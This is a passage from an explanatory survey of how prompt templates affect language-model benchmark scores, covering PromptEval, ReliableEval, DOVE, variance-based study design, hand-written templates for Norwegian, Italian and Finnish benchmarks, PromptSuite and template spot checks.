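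People who checked such filtered paraphrases found few faults. Annotators for *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared about 1,250 pairs of questions that had passed several automatic filters, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the dataset. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, kept 262 of 285 rewordings after two judge models screened them. The researchers inspected 50 rewordings and found no changes of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

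Comparing texts by their embeddings, or lists of numbers that represent them, is a weaker check. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between versions of a judge's instructions, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. But when annotators rated whether the versions required the same task, the average score was 76 out of 100.

Judge models also have limits. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to rate GPT-4o's rewordings of test questions from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o's ratings of its own rewordings matched the experts' rounded average 83% of the time, but the correlation with the experts' ratings was only 0.447. Correlations tend to be low when nearly all the ratings are high, so a low one doesn't make the judge useless, but it does make it a poor guide to which of two acceptable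 paraphrases is better.

Even a faithful paraphrase can change a question's difficulty. Two Llama 3.1 models scored about 2 to 3 points higher on reworded questions, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that machine rewording may make the language more standard, or that machine-written text may be easier for models. But GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored about 5 points lower, so evaluators can't correct for the effect by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

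## The cost of running many templates: PromptEval and after

Once an evaluator has a large template set, running it becomes the main expense. Running 100 templates on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions takes about 1.4 million calls per model. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, cost far more to test than other models. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 evaluating 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 other models, or at most $30 each. Repeating the same tests with 100 templates would cost about $43,000 for an average reasoning model.

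Polo and colleagues designed PromptEval to avoid most of these calls. It runs only a small share of the template-question pairs and uses a statistical model to predict the results for the rest.

### Template quality minus question difficulty

The statistics come from educational testing, where item response theory describes a student's chance of answering a question in terms of the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In PromptEval, templates take the place of students. Template $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$, question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the difference:

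$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Suppose one question has difficulty 0 and another has difficulty 2. With a template of quality 1, the language model has a 73% chance of answering the first correctly and a 27% chance on the second. With a template of quality 0, the chances are 50% and 12%. The better template raises the chance of a correct answer on both questions but doesn't change which one is easier. These difficulty and quality values apply to one language model on one task, so an evaluator fits them again for every model and task.

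The simplest form, known as the Rasch model, gives every template and every question its own number. That can be too many numbers to estimate. An LMENTRY task with 250 templates and 100 questions would need 350, while the smallest budget in the experiments was 200 calls per task. Polo and colleagues therefore also tried calculating a template's quality from its features. One version used counts of features such as line breaks, colons and capitalised words. Another used an embedding of the template's text, compressed to 25 numbers. Templates with similar features get similar quality estimates, so a result for one also helps estimate the others. The questions kept one number each, because describing them by embeddings didn't help in early tests.

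### Which cells to run

Picking cells completely at random would leave some templates with many results and others with almost none. PromptEval balances the sample instead:

1. Among the templates with the fewest results so far, pick one at random.
2. Among the questions not yet run with that template, pick one of those with the fewest results.
3. Run that template on that question, and repeat until the budget is gone.

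With 100 templates and 200 calls, each template gets two questions, and the calls are spread as evenly as possible over the questions. Logistic regression then finds the template qualities and question difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The regression takes a few seconds on a laptop.

To estimate a template's score, PromptEval combines the real results with the predictions. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of questions run with template $i$, $\bar{Y}_i$ the share of those that the model got right, and $\bar{p}_i$ the average predicted chance on the remaining questions, then

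$$\hat{S}_i = \lambda_i \bar{Y}_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\bar{p}_i$$

Suppose a test has 100 questions, the evaluator has run 10 of them with a template, and the model got 7 right. The predictions for the other 90 average 0.6, so the estimated accuracy for the template is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.61. Using only the 10 real results would give 0.70, but those questions may have been easy, which the evaluator can detect with the help of results from other templates. After doing this for every template, the evaluator sorts the estimates and finds the median or any other quantile.

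### Accuracy for a given budget

Polo and colleagues needed complete tables to check the estimates. They ran 100 templates on all of MMLU with 15 open models, about 21 million calls in total, and reused the published results of Mizrahi and colleagues for BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY. They then hid most of each table and tried to recover the distribution of scores from 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 cells per task.

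On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles across the 100 templates with about as many model calls as two ordinary single-template runs. Across all three benchmarks, the reported requirement was two to four runs. Estimating the median usually took only 200 calls per task, or 0.88% of the template-question pairs on MMLU. All 57 subjects together would take 11,400 calls, slightly fewer than one ordinary run.

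Extreme quantiles such as the 5th and 95th percentiles needed more calls. The 95th percentile of 100 templates depends on the few best ones, and at these budgets each of those has only a handful of results. If a template does unusually well for a reason its features don't capture, the fit tends to pull its estimate toward the others. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation conditions did, especially on small budgets. It proposes choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, so that a prompt with a few lucky results doesn't win. If only the best and worst scores matter, a search that concentrates its calls on promising candidates, as FormatSpread's does, makes more sense than a balanced sample.

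Polo and colleagues found that PromptEval did much better than averaging each template's own results. That baseline is easy to beat on small budgets. With two results per template, a plain average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the estimated distribution will be far too wide. Closeness to the true quantiles is a better test of the idea, and PromptEval's estimates of the median are impressively close.

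An evaluator who needs only the mean across templates doesn't need the statistical model. In a balanced sample, every template and every question appears about equally often, so the plain average of all the results is a good estimate. Mizrahi and colleagues did something similar for OpenAI's models, drawing a random template for each question.

PromptEval also still beat plain averaging, but by less, when Polo and colleagues kept only a fifth of the templates, which left 20 for MMLU. Errors were larger for MMLU subjects with many questions, where a fixed number of calls covers a smaller part of the table. The most accurate version used embeddings from a small language model that the researchers had trained on complete tables from other models. Training took 70 GPU-hours, and finding good settings took about 350 more. They expect ordinary embeddings and a somewhat larger budget to be more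 practical in most cases.

### What the proof assumes

The paper also proves that PromptEval is consistent, meaning that its estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and questions grow. The proof has three conditions. First, the numbers that describe each template and question must stay within fixed bounds. Second, every template must have the same number of unrun questions, and this number must grow fast enough relative to the number of templates. Third, the logistic model must be true, and the fitted values must approach the true ones.

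The last condition matters most. The logistic model assigns each template a single quality number for all questions and adjusts only for each question's difficulty. But a real template may work better for some questions than others. For instance, one that separates the answer options with commas might lower a model's accuracy only when the options themselves contain commas. A single number can't represent that, though the resulting prediction errors may partly cancel when the evaluator averages over many questions.

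The proof also doesn't fully cover the experiments. Polo and colleagues cite standard results showing that the fitted values of a logistic regression approach the true ones when the number of features is fixed. In their experiments each question had its own difficulty, so the number of values to fit grew with the test, and those results don't directly apply. The checks against complete tables are therefore better evidence than the theorem, because they would have exposed large errors whether or not the logistic model was true.

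### Fifteen models on MMLU

The complete MMLU tables, which are useful in themselves, include results for versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, Falcon and Flan-T5, all from 2024 or earlier. The templates came from a procedure like FormatSpread's, which swapped separators, spaces and similar details, so the results show the effects of format more than wording.

Averaged over all 57 subjects, each model's spread was fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. A template that helps in law may hurt in chemistry, so its effects partly cancel in the overall average. Random changes in answers also tend to cancel over all of MMLU. A subject has about 250 questions on average, so a few borderline answers that change for no systematic reason will move its score more than the overall score.

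Polo and colleagues also looked for templates that worked well across subjects and models. They used Kendall's W again, this time to compare rankings of templates rather than models. First they ranked the 100 templates for each model in each subject and measured how well a model's rankings agreed across subjects. W was 0.45 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B, the highest of the 15 models, so some templates worked well for that model in many subjects. It was 0.10 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.06 for the larger of the two Flan-T5 models. Then they measured how well the rankings within each subject agreed across models, and W never rose much above 0.25. No template was reliably good across models, which agrees with what Sclar and colleagues had found on other tasks.

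One of the top-ranked templates put a comma after almost every word of the instruction, which began "The, following, are, multiple, choice, questions". A person probably wouldn't choose that template by hand. The researchers suggest that the commas may help a model separate the parts of the prompt, but they didn't test this.

Others have used the public data to develop further methods. PromptEval treats each model and subject separately. *N²* (2025), a software package for filling in incomplete tables, also uses similarities between models and between subjects, so known results for one model can help estimate the score distribution of another. Its estimates improved as the share of known entries grew.

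### Rewording the judge's instructions

The same method works when a judge model's template varies. Polo and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4o-mini, scores models' responses to 805 instructions. They generated 10,000 versions of the judge's template with ChatGPT and removed versions that were too similar until 100 remained. The models under test always received the same prompts, so any change in their scores came from the judge.

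PromptEval needed 1,600 of the 80,500 possible judgments, or about 2%, to estimate the distribution of scores much better than plain averaging did. In the full data, 36% of the judge templates changed the ranking of the four models. Some templates raised the scores of all four, which does no harm to a ranking, but others evidently favoured particular models. The models, which included Llama-2-70B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, were similar in ability, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. The ranking would probably have been more stable with models that differed more in ability.

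*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested 50 judge prompts to find out which style of instruction makes judges reliable, measuring reliability by agreement between different judge models. Grouping the prompts by the role assigned to the judge, sentence structure, layout of the criteria, length, choice of verb or brevity made no more difference than grouping them at random. With only 50 prompts, the study could have missed weak effects, but it gives evaluators no basis for picking one good judge template and keeping it.

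### ReliableEval: how many prompts are enough

PromptEval requires a finite list of templates. If an evaluator also varies the order of the answer options and the choice of solved examples, there are too many possible prompts to list. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) instead draw prompt variations at random and ask how many draws are enough for a stable estimate of the mean and variance of the scores.

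They call an evaluation with $n$ variations reliable if, for both statistics,

$$P\left(\,|\mu(S') - \mu(S)| > \epsilon\,\right) < \delta$$

Here $S$ is the set of all equivalent variations, $S'$ is a random sample of $n$ of them, and $\mu$ is the mean or the variance. They suggest $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so the estimated mean should be within 1 percentage point of the true mean with 90% confidence.

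The true mean over all variations is unknown, so Lior and colleagues approximate it by running one reference model on $N = 100$ random variations and treating the result as the truth. They then take subsets of increasing size, starting from 1, and record how far each subset's mean and variance are from those of the full set. The required $n$ is the smallest size at which the 95th percentile of these errors is at most 0.01. All the other models then run on $n$ variations instead of 100. If that is still too expensive, the evaluator can use fewer and report a wider margin.

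The reference model was Llama-3.3-70B. The tests were MMLU, the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. This table gives each model's mean score in percent, with the standard deviation across prompt variations in brackets, calculated from the published variances. (Those are rounded, so the smallest values are approximate.)

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU |
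|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 (3.0) | 47 (1.7) | 85 (under 1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38 (3.2) | 27 (1.0) | 79 (1.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 (7.1) | 37 (1.4) | 75 (5.6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 (2.0) | 37 (7.0) | 86 (under 1) |
| Grok-3 | 47 (1.7) | 43 (1.4) | 86 (1.0) |

Lior and colleagues conclude that even the top models of the time were substantially sensitive to their prompts. The figures support this for DeepSeek-V3 on two of the tests and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimpleQA, but the rest of the evidence is weaker than it looks. On SimpleQA, each prompt variation was also tested on a new sample of 1,000 questions from about 4,000. Changing the questions alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 points, close to the standard deviations of the other four models. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so answers that changed purely at random could produce a standard deviation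 of up to about 3.5 points.

They also note that the models' score ranges often overlap, so someone could pick a prompt to support a preferred ranking. That may be true, but overlap alone doesn't establish it, because the ranges could overlap even if one model beat another by 2 points under every prompt. Where all the models run on the same variations, comparing their scores prompt by prompt would show whether the ranking changes.

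The number of variations needed depends heavily on the model. By a standard approximation, estimating the mean of GPQA scores to within 1 point with 90% confidence takes about 27 variations at Llama-3.3-70B's standard deviation and almost 140 at DeepSeek-V3's. The recipe can't return a number above 100, because a subset containing all 100 variations matches the full set exactly. An evaluator who gets an answer near 100 should increase $N$ and repeat the calculation.

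A cheaper reference model can reduce the initial cost. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many variations as Llama-3.3-70B on the tests, so the number chosen for the smaller model was also safe for the larger one. It is less clear whether a small model's number would be safe for a model from another company. Lior and colleagues paid $420 for the runs of the reference model, $100 for GPT-4o and $60 for each of the other three.

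ReliableEval runs complete sets of questions for each variation, so it saves calls only by limiting the number of variations, whereas PromptEval also skips most questions for each template. But ReliableEval works with any kind of score, while PromptEval's basic model needs answers that are either right or wrong. Other scores must be adjusted, for example by counting everything above a threshold as right.

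### DOVE: 250 million published predictions

Another way to reduce costs is for one group to pay for a very large table and let everyone use it. In 2025 Habba, Arviv and colleagues, in *DOVE*, published more than 250 million model predictions on multiple-choice questions. They took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, including the 57 subjects of MMLU, and varied five parts of the prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Number of versions |
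|---|---|
| Labels of the options (letters, numerals and so on) | 6 |
| Separator between options | 7 |
| Order of the options | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 13 |
| Solved examples (none or five) | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 6,552 prompts per question, or about 51 million per model. The researchers wrote and checked the 13 wordings themselves, drawing on existing benchmarks and earlier paraphrases. They ran five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama, an OLMo model and Mistral-7B. This took about 5,000 GPU-hours and would cost at least $25,000 on a commercial cloud, or about $1 per 10,000 predictions. Running commercial models at that scale would have been too expensive.

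In the most extreme result, OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Guessing would score 25%, so failing to understand the questions can't by itself explain the 1%. The six orders of the options probably explain much of the range. One order always puts the correct answer first. A model that tends to choose the first option would score close to 100% with that order and close to 0% with an order that always puts the correct answer elsewhere. This tendency is a real weakness of the model, but a benchmark that shuffles its options would never produce such scores.

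Mistral's accuracy, averaged over everything else, differed by 8 points between the best and worst wording. With the benchmark's original prompts, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its average in 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Adding five solved examples consistently narrowed the range of scores, but the range often remained above 20 points.

Habba and colleagues also used the data to compare ways of finding a good prompt with a limited number of predictions. Choosing the best label style, separator, wording and so on separately worked better than taking the complete prompt with the highest observed score. The second method became reliable only after tens of millions of predictions. This makes sense because a few thousand results contain hundreds of examples of each label style but at most a few of any complete prompt, so the highest score is mostly luck.

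The published records include each model's full response and the probabilities of its tokens, so other researchers can score the same answers differently without rerunning the models. They can also test a method like PromptEval by hiding part of the table. Habba and colleagues invite others to contribute results and have added the Llama-3.3-70B data from ReliableEval. But DOVE can't provide a score for a model that isn't in it. It covers only multiple-choice questions so far, and its original five models are small and now old.

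### More templates or more questions

On a fixed budget, each call spent on another template is a call not spent on another question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, offers a way to decide between them. The evaluator runs a small pilot study, estimates how much of the variation in results comes from each source, and calculates the expected error of larger designs. With $N$ questions and $V$ templates, the main terms for a single model are

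$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question} \times \text{template}}}{N V} + \dots$$

The last of these terms covers the extent to which templates suit some questions better than others, an effect that PromptEval's logistic model leaves out. The second term doesn't contain $N$, so adding questions never reduces it. An evaluator who adds questions but uses only one template will get narrower error bars around a score that still partly reflects that template. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one judge prompt contained the right value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, less often than with 100.

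For MMLU, Messing used 200 questions, four templates and three models. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the templates, and all the terms involving templates made up 2.7% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the questions. The best plan was therefore to use all the questions before adding templates. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with running every question once under one template. Repeating the same prompt three times wasted calls.

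Those percentages are for a test of 200 questions. On all 14,000, the variance due to the choice of questions would be about 70 times smaller, but the variance due to the choice of templates would stay the same. The 2.7% figure therefore understates how much extra templates help on a large benchmark.

On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between the three judge models were the largest source of variance, at 43.8%. Differences in how the judges treated particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for under 0.5% on its own, but 12.4% came from its effect varying between judges. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions cut the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

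### Estimates for a given pool

All these methods estimate how a model scores over a given pool of templates, but none shows whether the pool is a good one. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the templates becomes the key challenge once running them takes little compute. For example, PromptEval could have estimated T0's low median score over the T0 team's HellaSwag templates very accurately without revealing that T0 did far better with no instruction.

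*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes a test's reliability from its validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the models, and validity is whether the test measures the right thing. More model calls can improve reliability without affecting validity.

Equal weighting is a problem here, as it was for averages over machine-written paraphrases. A plain average over DOVE gives prompts that label answer options with Greek letters, which few users would write, as much weight as prompts that label them A, B, C and D. A weighted average could correct for this but would require data on how people write prompts.

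A single template can change a study's conclusion. Messing's MMLU study originally had a fifth template, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were incomplete. Messing excluded it because all the templates had to ask for the same form of answer. Including it and counting the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the templates' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of wording, but many users would leave out that instruction.

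## How benchmark makers obtain templates now

Statistical methods have made it possible to run a large template set with little computation, but someone still has to supply the templates. Recent benchmarks use three approaches. Some research groups ask native speakers to write a few templates per task, some use software to generate variations of one template, and others publish results for a single template and try two alternatives on part of the data.

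### Templates written by native speakers

Several benchmarks for languages other than English use hand-written templates. *NorEval* (2025), from the University of Oslo and the National Library of Norway, has 24 Norwegian datasets and over 100 templates. Evalita-LLM, the Italian benchmark by Magnini and colleagues, has ten tasks. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar collection for Finnish. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a paper on an EU-funded collection of web text, describes a test suite that combines benchmarks in nine languages, including NorEval and FIN-bench-v2. The suite has more than 500 templates for 127 tasks.

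| Benchmark | Who wrote the templates | Templates per task | How scores are summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NorEval* | Three native speakers, then a linguistics student | 4 to 6 | Maximum |
| Magnini and colleagues | The researchers, starting from existing templates for similar tasks | 6 for multiple choice, 2 for written answers | Maximum, average and combined score |
| Kytöniemi and colleagues | Three people | 5 in each of two forms | Median, when choosing tasks |
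| *HPLT 3.0* | Native speakers and translators | 3 to 7 | Maximum |

The NorEval team gave its writers a description of each task, the names of the data fields and some English templates from PromptSource. The writers could translate the templates or write their own. They also had to supply the answer words, such as "positiv" and "negativ" for reviews.

The paper describes no separate review of the finished templates. The same team was stricter with two datasets for which students wrote requests and model answers. The students did a practice round, got feedback, and later checked each other's work.

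Two templates in the paper's appendix look faulty. One of the five templates for Belebele, a reading test, contains the question and the four options but not the passage. A Nynorsk template for a commonsense test marks the options with dashes, but its target answer is a letter from A to E, while the target in the Bokmål version is the text of an option. (Nynorsk and Bokmål are the two written forms of Norwegian.) These may be misprints that don't affect the software. If the faults are real, they have little effect on a model's maximum score across templates, because lower scores don't count, but they would affect an average.

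Magnini and colleagues built their templates from parts instead. The six for multiple-choice tasks are:

1. a question, such as "What sentiment does the following tweet express?"
2. a one-sentence description of the task, then the question
3. the question, then a list of lettered options
4. the description, the question and the lettered options
5. a statement, such as "The following tweet expresses a sentiment"
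6. the description, then the statement

Their guidelines required templates to be entirely in Italian, including the answer words, and as short as possible. They also ruled out openings that assign the model a role.

For quality control they relied mainly on test runs with six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They dropped templates that didn't work with any model and looked for templates whose results differed enough to justify running them all. The spreads in their tables therefore partly reflect this selection and may overstate the effect of an ordinary rewording.

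By contrast, the HPLT team preferred tasks on which scores varied little across templates and the best template seldom changed during training, because it wanted to compare sets of training data. Only 26 tasks in seven languages met all its criteria. A low spread on those tasks would be weak evidence of a low spread on Norwegian or Spanish tasks in general.

Kytöniemi and colleagues also used their templates to choose tasks. They trained small models and tested them repeatedly during training. For each template, they took the median of the last five scores and checked whether it beat the baseline by more than three standard deviations of those scores. They then took the median result across the five templates, so a task passed if at least three of them did.

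### Why translating English templates may not be enough

Most Norwegians write Bokmål, but an estimated 10% to 15% use Nynorsk. "Give a brief summary of the following text" is "Gi et kortfattet sammendrag av følgende tekst" in Bokmål and "Gje eit kortfatta samandrag av følgande tekst" in Nynorsk. Five of the seven words differ, so a benchmark that covers both standards needs two versions of most templates.

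Grammar can also make it hard to fit slot values and answer words into a template. The English word "positive" fits any subject, but a Norwegian adjective has to agree with its noun. A review ("anmeldelsen") is "positiv", while a document ("dokumentet") is "positivt". Someone who swapped one noun for the other would have to change the answer words too, or likelihood scoring would compare two ungrammatical sentences. Finnish adds case endings to nouns, so "in Helsinki" is "Helsingissä", and software can't just insert a city's name into a Finnish version of "What happened in {city}?"

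A template may also need to specify the language of the answer. The NorEval team read 100 answers from instruction-tuned models on four tasks and classed 23% as switching language, often to English, Swedish or Danish. The team suggests stating the desired written standard in the instruction, a detail that an English original would not need.

The size of these effects on scores is unclear. NorEval and the HPLT suite both mix newly written templates with hand-translated PromptSource templates, and their results don't separate the two. A careful translator can fix the grammar, but the translation will still pose the task as the English original does.

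Native writers don't prevent every problem either. Four of NorEval's five instruction-tuned models scored 0% on completing Bokmål idioms, even with their best template. One of them had scored 56.1% before instruction tuning. The task requires the exact missing word. The team read 25 of the answers and found that many were in another language or showed that the model had misunderstood the instruction. As with T0 on HellaSwag, the whole template set seems to have suited these models badly, and taking the score from the best template can't correct for that.

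### How far the Italian results differed

NorEval's main tables give only each model's maximum, so they don't show how much the templates mattered. Magnini and colleagues publish the score for every template. The largest differences came from listing the options. This table shows percent accuracy on a task built from public bodies' frequently asked questions, for the six anonymous models:

| Model | Template 2 (no list) | Template 4 (lettered list) |
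|---|---|---|
| LLM-1 | 35.66 | 38.90 |
| LLM-2 | 44.89 | 87.78 |
| LLM-3 | 44.89 | 29.43 |
| LLM-4 | 44.64 | 57.36 |
| LLM-5 | 39.15 | 98.00 |
| LLM-6 | 45.89 | 71.82 |

LLM-5 was second to last with one template and nearly perfect with the other. Both templates use the same description and question, but the evaluators compared the probabilities of single letters with template 4 and the length-corrected probabilities of full answers with template 2. The gap therefore reflects differences in both the prompt and the scoring.

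Templates 1 and 2 give a better idea of the effect of wording, since they differ only by one sentence that describes the task. On the frequently asked questions, that sentence changed no model's score by more than 1.5 points. On sentiment analysis, scored with F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall), it raised LLM-5's score from 41.1 to 59.4 and lowered LLM-4's from 53.0 to 38.7. On textual entailment, the Italian version of natural language inference, the largest change was about 12 points, but only 2.5 when the researchers added a few solved examples to the prompts.

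No template was best for every model. On entailment, four different templates produced the six models' best scores. (The paper's text says five, but its table shows four.)

### PromptSuite: one template in, many prompts out

Habba, Dahan and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSuite*, describe a program that turns an ordinary benchmark into a multi-prompt one. (Habba also led the DOVE project.) The program divides a prompt into four parts and can change each one separately:

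| Part | Example | Available changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Please answer the following questions." | Rewording by a language model; changes to spacing, letter case and punctuation; typing errors |
| Format | "Q: {question} A: {answer}" | Formatting changes |
| Solved examples | Questions with their answers | Formatting changes; different examples, number or order |
| Content | The test question itself | Formatting changes and typing errors; extra text on the same subject, written by a language model |

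The user still has to write the instruction and the format, with slots named after the columns in the data file. The user then chooses the changes and the number of versions. In the paper's example, three versions of the instruction and three of the format give nine prompts per question. Three versions of each of the four parts would give 81, so the program can draw a random sample of the combinations.

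This takes only a few lines of code, and people who don't program can use the same functions on a web page. The program generates far more variations than a volunteer would write, but they all start from one template and, like FormatSpread's formats, will probably share its faults.

Two annotators read 100 machine-written paraphrases and judged that 96 kept the original meaning. One of the failures replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone", and others dropped an opening such as "you are an expert in QA". The 4% error rate is lower than Mizrahi and colleagues found with the same prompting method, but with only 100 paraphrases, the true rate could be from about 2% to 10%.

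Habba and colleagues write that all the program's changes preserve the meaning, but the manual check covered only the paraphrases. Typing errors and added text could alter a test question, as Tran's results for word-level changes suggest. Users who choose those options should probably read a sample of the changed prompts.

The case studies covered nine tasks: general knowledge, school mathematics, sentiment, translation, summarization, graduate-level science, programming and two kinds of question answering. The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on 50 questions per dataset, with up to 25 variations of each question, and collected about 37,000 outputs. The variations changed the wording of the instruction, the format and the solved examples.

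Habba and colleagues report that both models were sensitive to the changes on all nine tasks. In their main example, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 20% to 50%, or from 10 to 25 right answers on 50 questions. If the model had answered every question at random with a 35% chance of success, the best and worst of 25 runs would differ by about 27 points on average. The observed range of 30 points is therefore weak evidence that some variations were better than others, though it does show how unreliable a single run on 50 questions can be.

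A further experiment changed one part of the prompt at a time on three of the tasks. Changing the solved examples made Llama's scores vary a lot on GPQA-Diamond and hardly at all on the other two. Changing the formatting barely affected GPT-4o-mini's scores on GPQA-Diamond but had a larger effect on SQuAD, a reading test. Each task had 50 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, the results don't support saving money by always varying the same part.

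### Spot checks in two benchmarks from 2026

A cheaper option is to keep one template for the main results and test a few others on a sample. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this. It tests whether models point out flaws in a user's input, such as a missing image or a contradiction. The main evaluation covers 14 models and 3,146 flawed inputs. The template check used three of those models, 300 inputs (25 from each of 12 types of flaw) and three versions of the prompt: the original, a formal one and a concise one. No version included a hint that the input might contain an error.

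The table shows the benchmark's overall quality score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original | Formal | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0 | 39.2 | 37.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 20.6 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.5 | 18.2 | 16.5 |

The largest shift from the original was 2.9 points, for Gemini-3-Pro, and the order of the three models never changed. Li and colleagues conclude that performance is stable across the versions.

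That conclusion is fair for large differences such as Qwen's lead, but less reassuring for small ones. Gemini-3-Pro's lead over GPT-5-mini grew from 3.1 points with the original prompt to 7.0 with the concise one, because the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. In the main ranking, 7 of the 13 gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than 2.9 points, and the check included no pair of neighbours. Judging by the published confidence intervals, a single score based on 300 inputs is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the check can't establish whether the wording caused these small shifts.

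Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, ran a larger check for a benchmark of models for the German public sector. They tested 15 of their 39 models on summaries of 850 EU legal documents. One prompt was generic, one was the benchmark's normal prompt, with a role and some context, and one asked for a summary with four specified sections. (The paper prints the generic prompt as "Translate the following text." This is probably a misprint, since the models scored almost as well with it as with the others.)

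For a typical model, the best and worst of the three overall scores differed by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.683, which means that about 17 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order when the prompt changed. Models moved by up to seven places. Most of the movement was in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, and the top and bottom groups stayed apart. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the results as broad tiers rather than an exact order, which seems right.

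The most specific of the three prompts describes the layout of the reference summaries, so the three aren't paraphrases of one another. The extra information presumably explains part of that prompt's higher average score, and rewording alone might have had a smaller effect.

Many of the largest prompt effects in earlier studies came from tasks where the marking required one exact form of answer. A summarization test can't reveal those effects. The measures used by Dalerci and colleagues compare the meaning and facts of a summary with those of a reference, so answers in many forms can score well. This makes it debatable whether summarization is a conservative test, as they call it because it gives models the most freedom in how to respond.

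A spot check can show that a benchmark's broad conclusions don't depend on one exact wording, at least for the models and tasks tested. It is much worse at finding rare failures. If one wording in ten badly hurt a model's performance, two new wordings chosen at random would both miss the problem 81% of the time. A spot check also can't show that the models left out are unaffected, or detect a fault that all three versions share.

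### What the writing costs

The cost of writing templates is poorly documented. Of the benchmarks described here, only NorEval reports pay. The linguistics student who adapted its templates to Nynorsk earned 227 Norwegian kroner (about $20) an hour, a rate the state regulates by level of education. The paper doesn't report how many hours the work took or whether the three people who wrote the Bokmål versions were paid.

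The sum was probably small. NorEval has eight Nynorsk datasets, so at five templates each, the student had about 40 to adapt. At a rough guess of ten minutes per template, that would take less than seven hours and cost about $130. Writing and testing new templates would take longer, and salaried researchers probably do much of that work as part of their jobs. The HPLT paper, for example, thanks two colleagues for their help with the French and Ukrainian templates but doesn't report how many hours they spent.

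Figures for computation are easier to find. Magnini and colleagues report that running all their tasks and templates took between 13.6 and 29.3 hours per model on one graphics processor. They used fewer templates for written answers because those take more computation. According to the published designs, MMPCBench's spot check needed 2,700 responses, about 6% as many as its main evaluation, and MÖVE's needed 38,250 summaries, a third of them with the benchmark's normal prompt. For each check, the researchers had to write only two extra prompts.

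## Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

When two templates give different scores, either the model answered worse under one of them or the scoring rule failed to recognize its answers. Some of the largest effects in earlier studies look like scoring failures, such as GPT-3.5's score of 4% on questions with only two possible answers.

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from how answers are scored. Romanou and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion in the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, where up to half of the variance in a model's results comes from changes that don't affect a question's correct answer. The two studies changed different parts of the prompt, scored the answers differently and measured different quantities, so both could be largely right.

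### How a marking rule turns right answers into errors

One of Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates specifies the answer format "I have chosen option [choice]". Another ends with "Response:", and a third numbers the options from 1 to 4. A model that answers correctly might therefore begin its reply with "I", "B" or "2", depending on the template. Comparing the probabilities of the four option labels as the first token of the reply works for the second template. With the first, the most probable first token is "I", so all four labels are very unlikely, and the most probable label may have little to do with the answer the model would have written.

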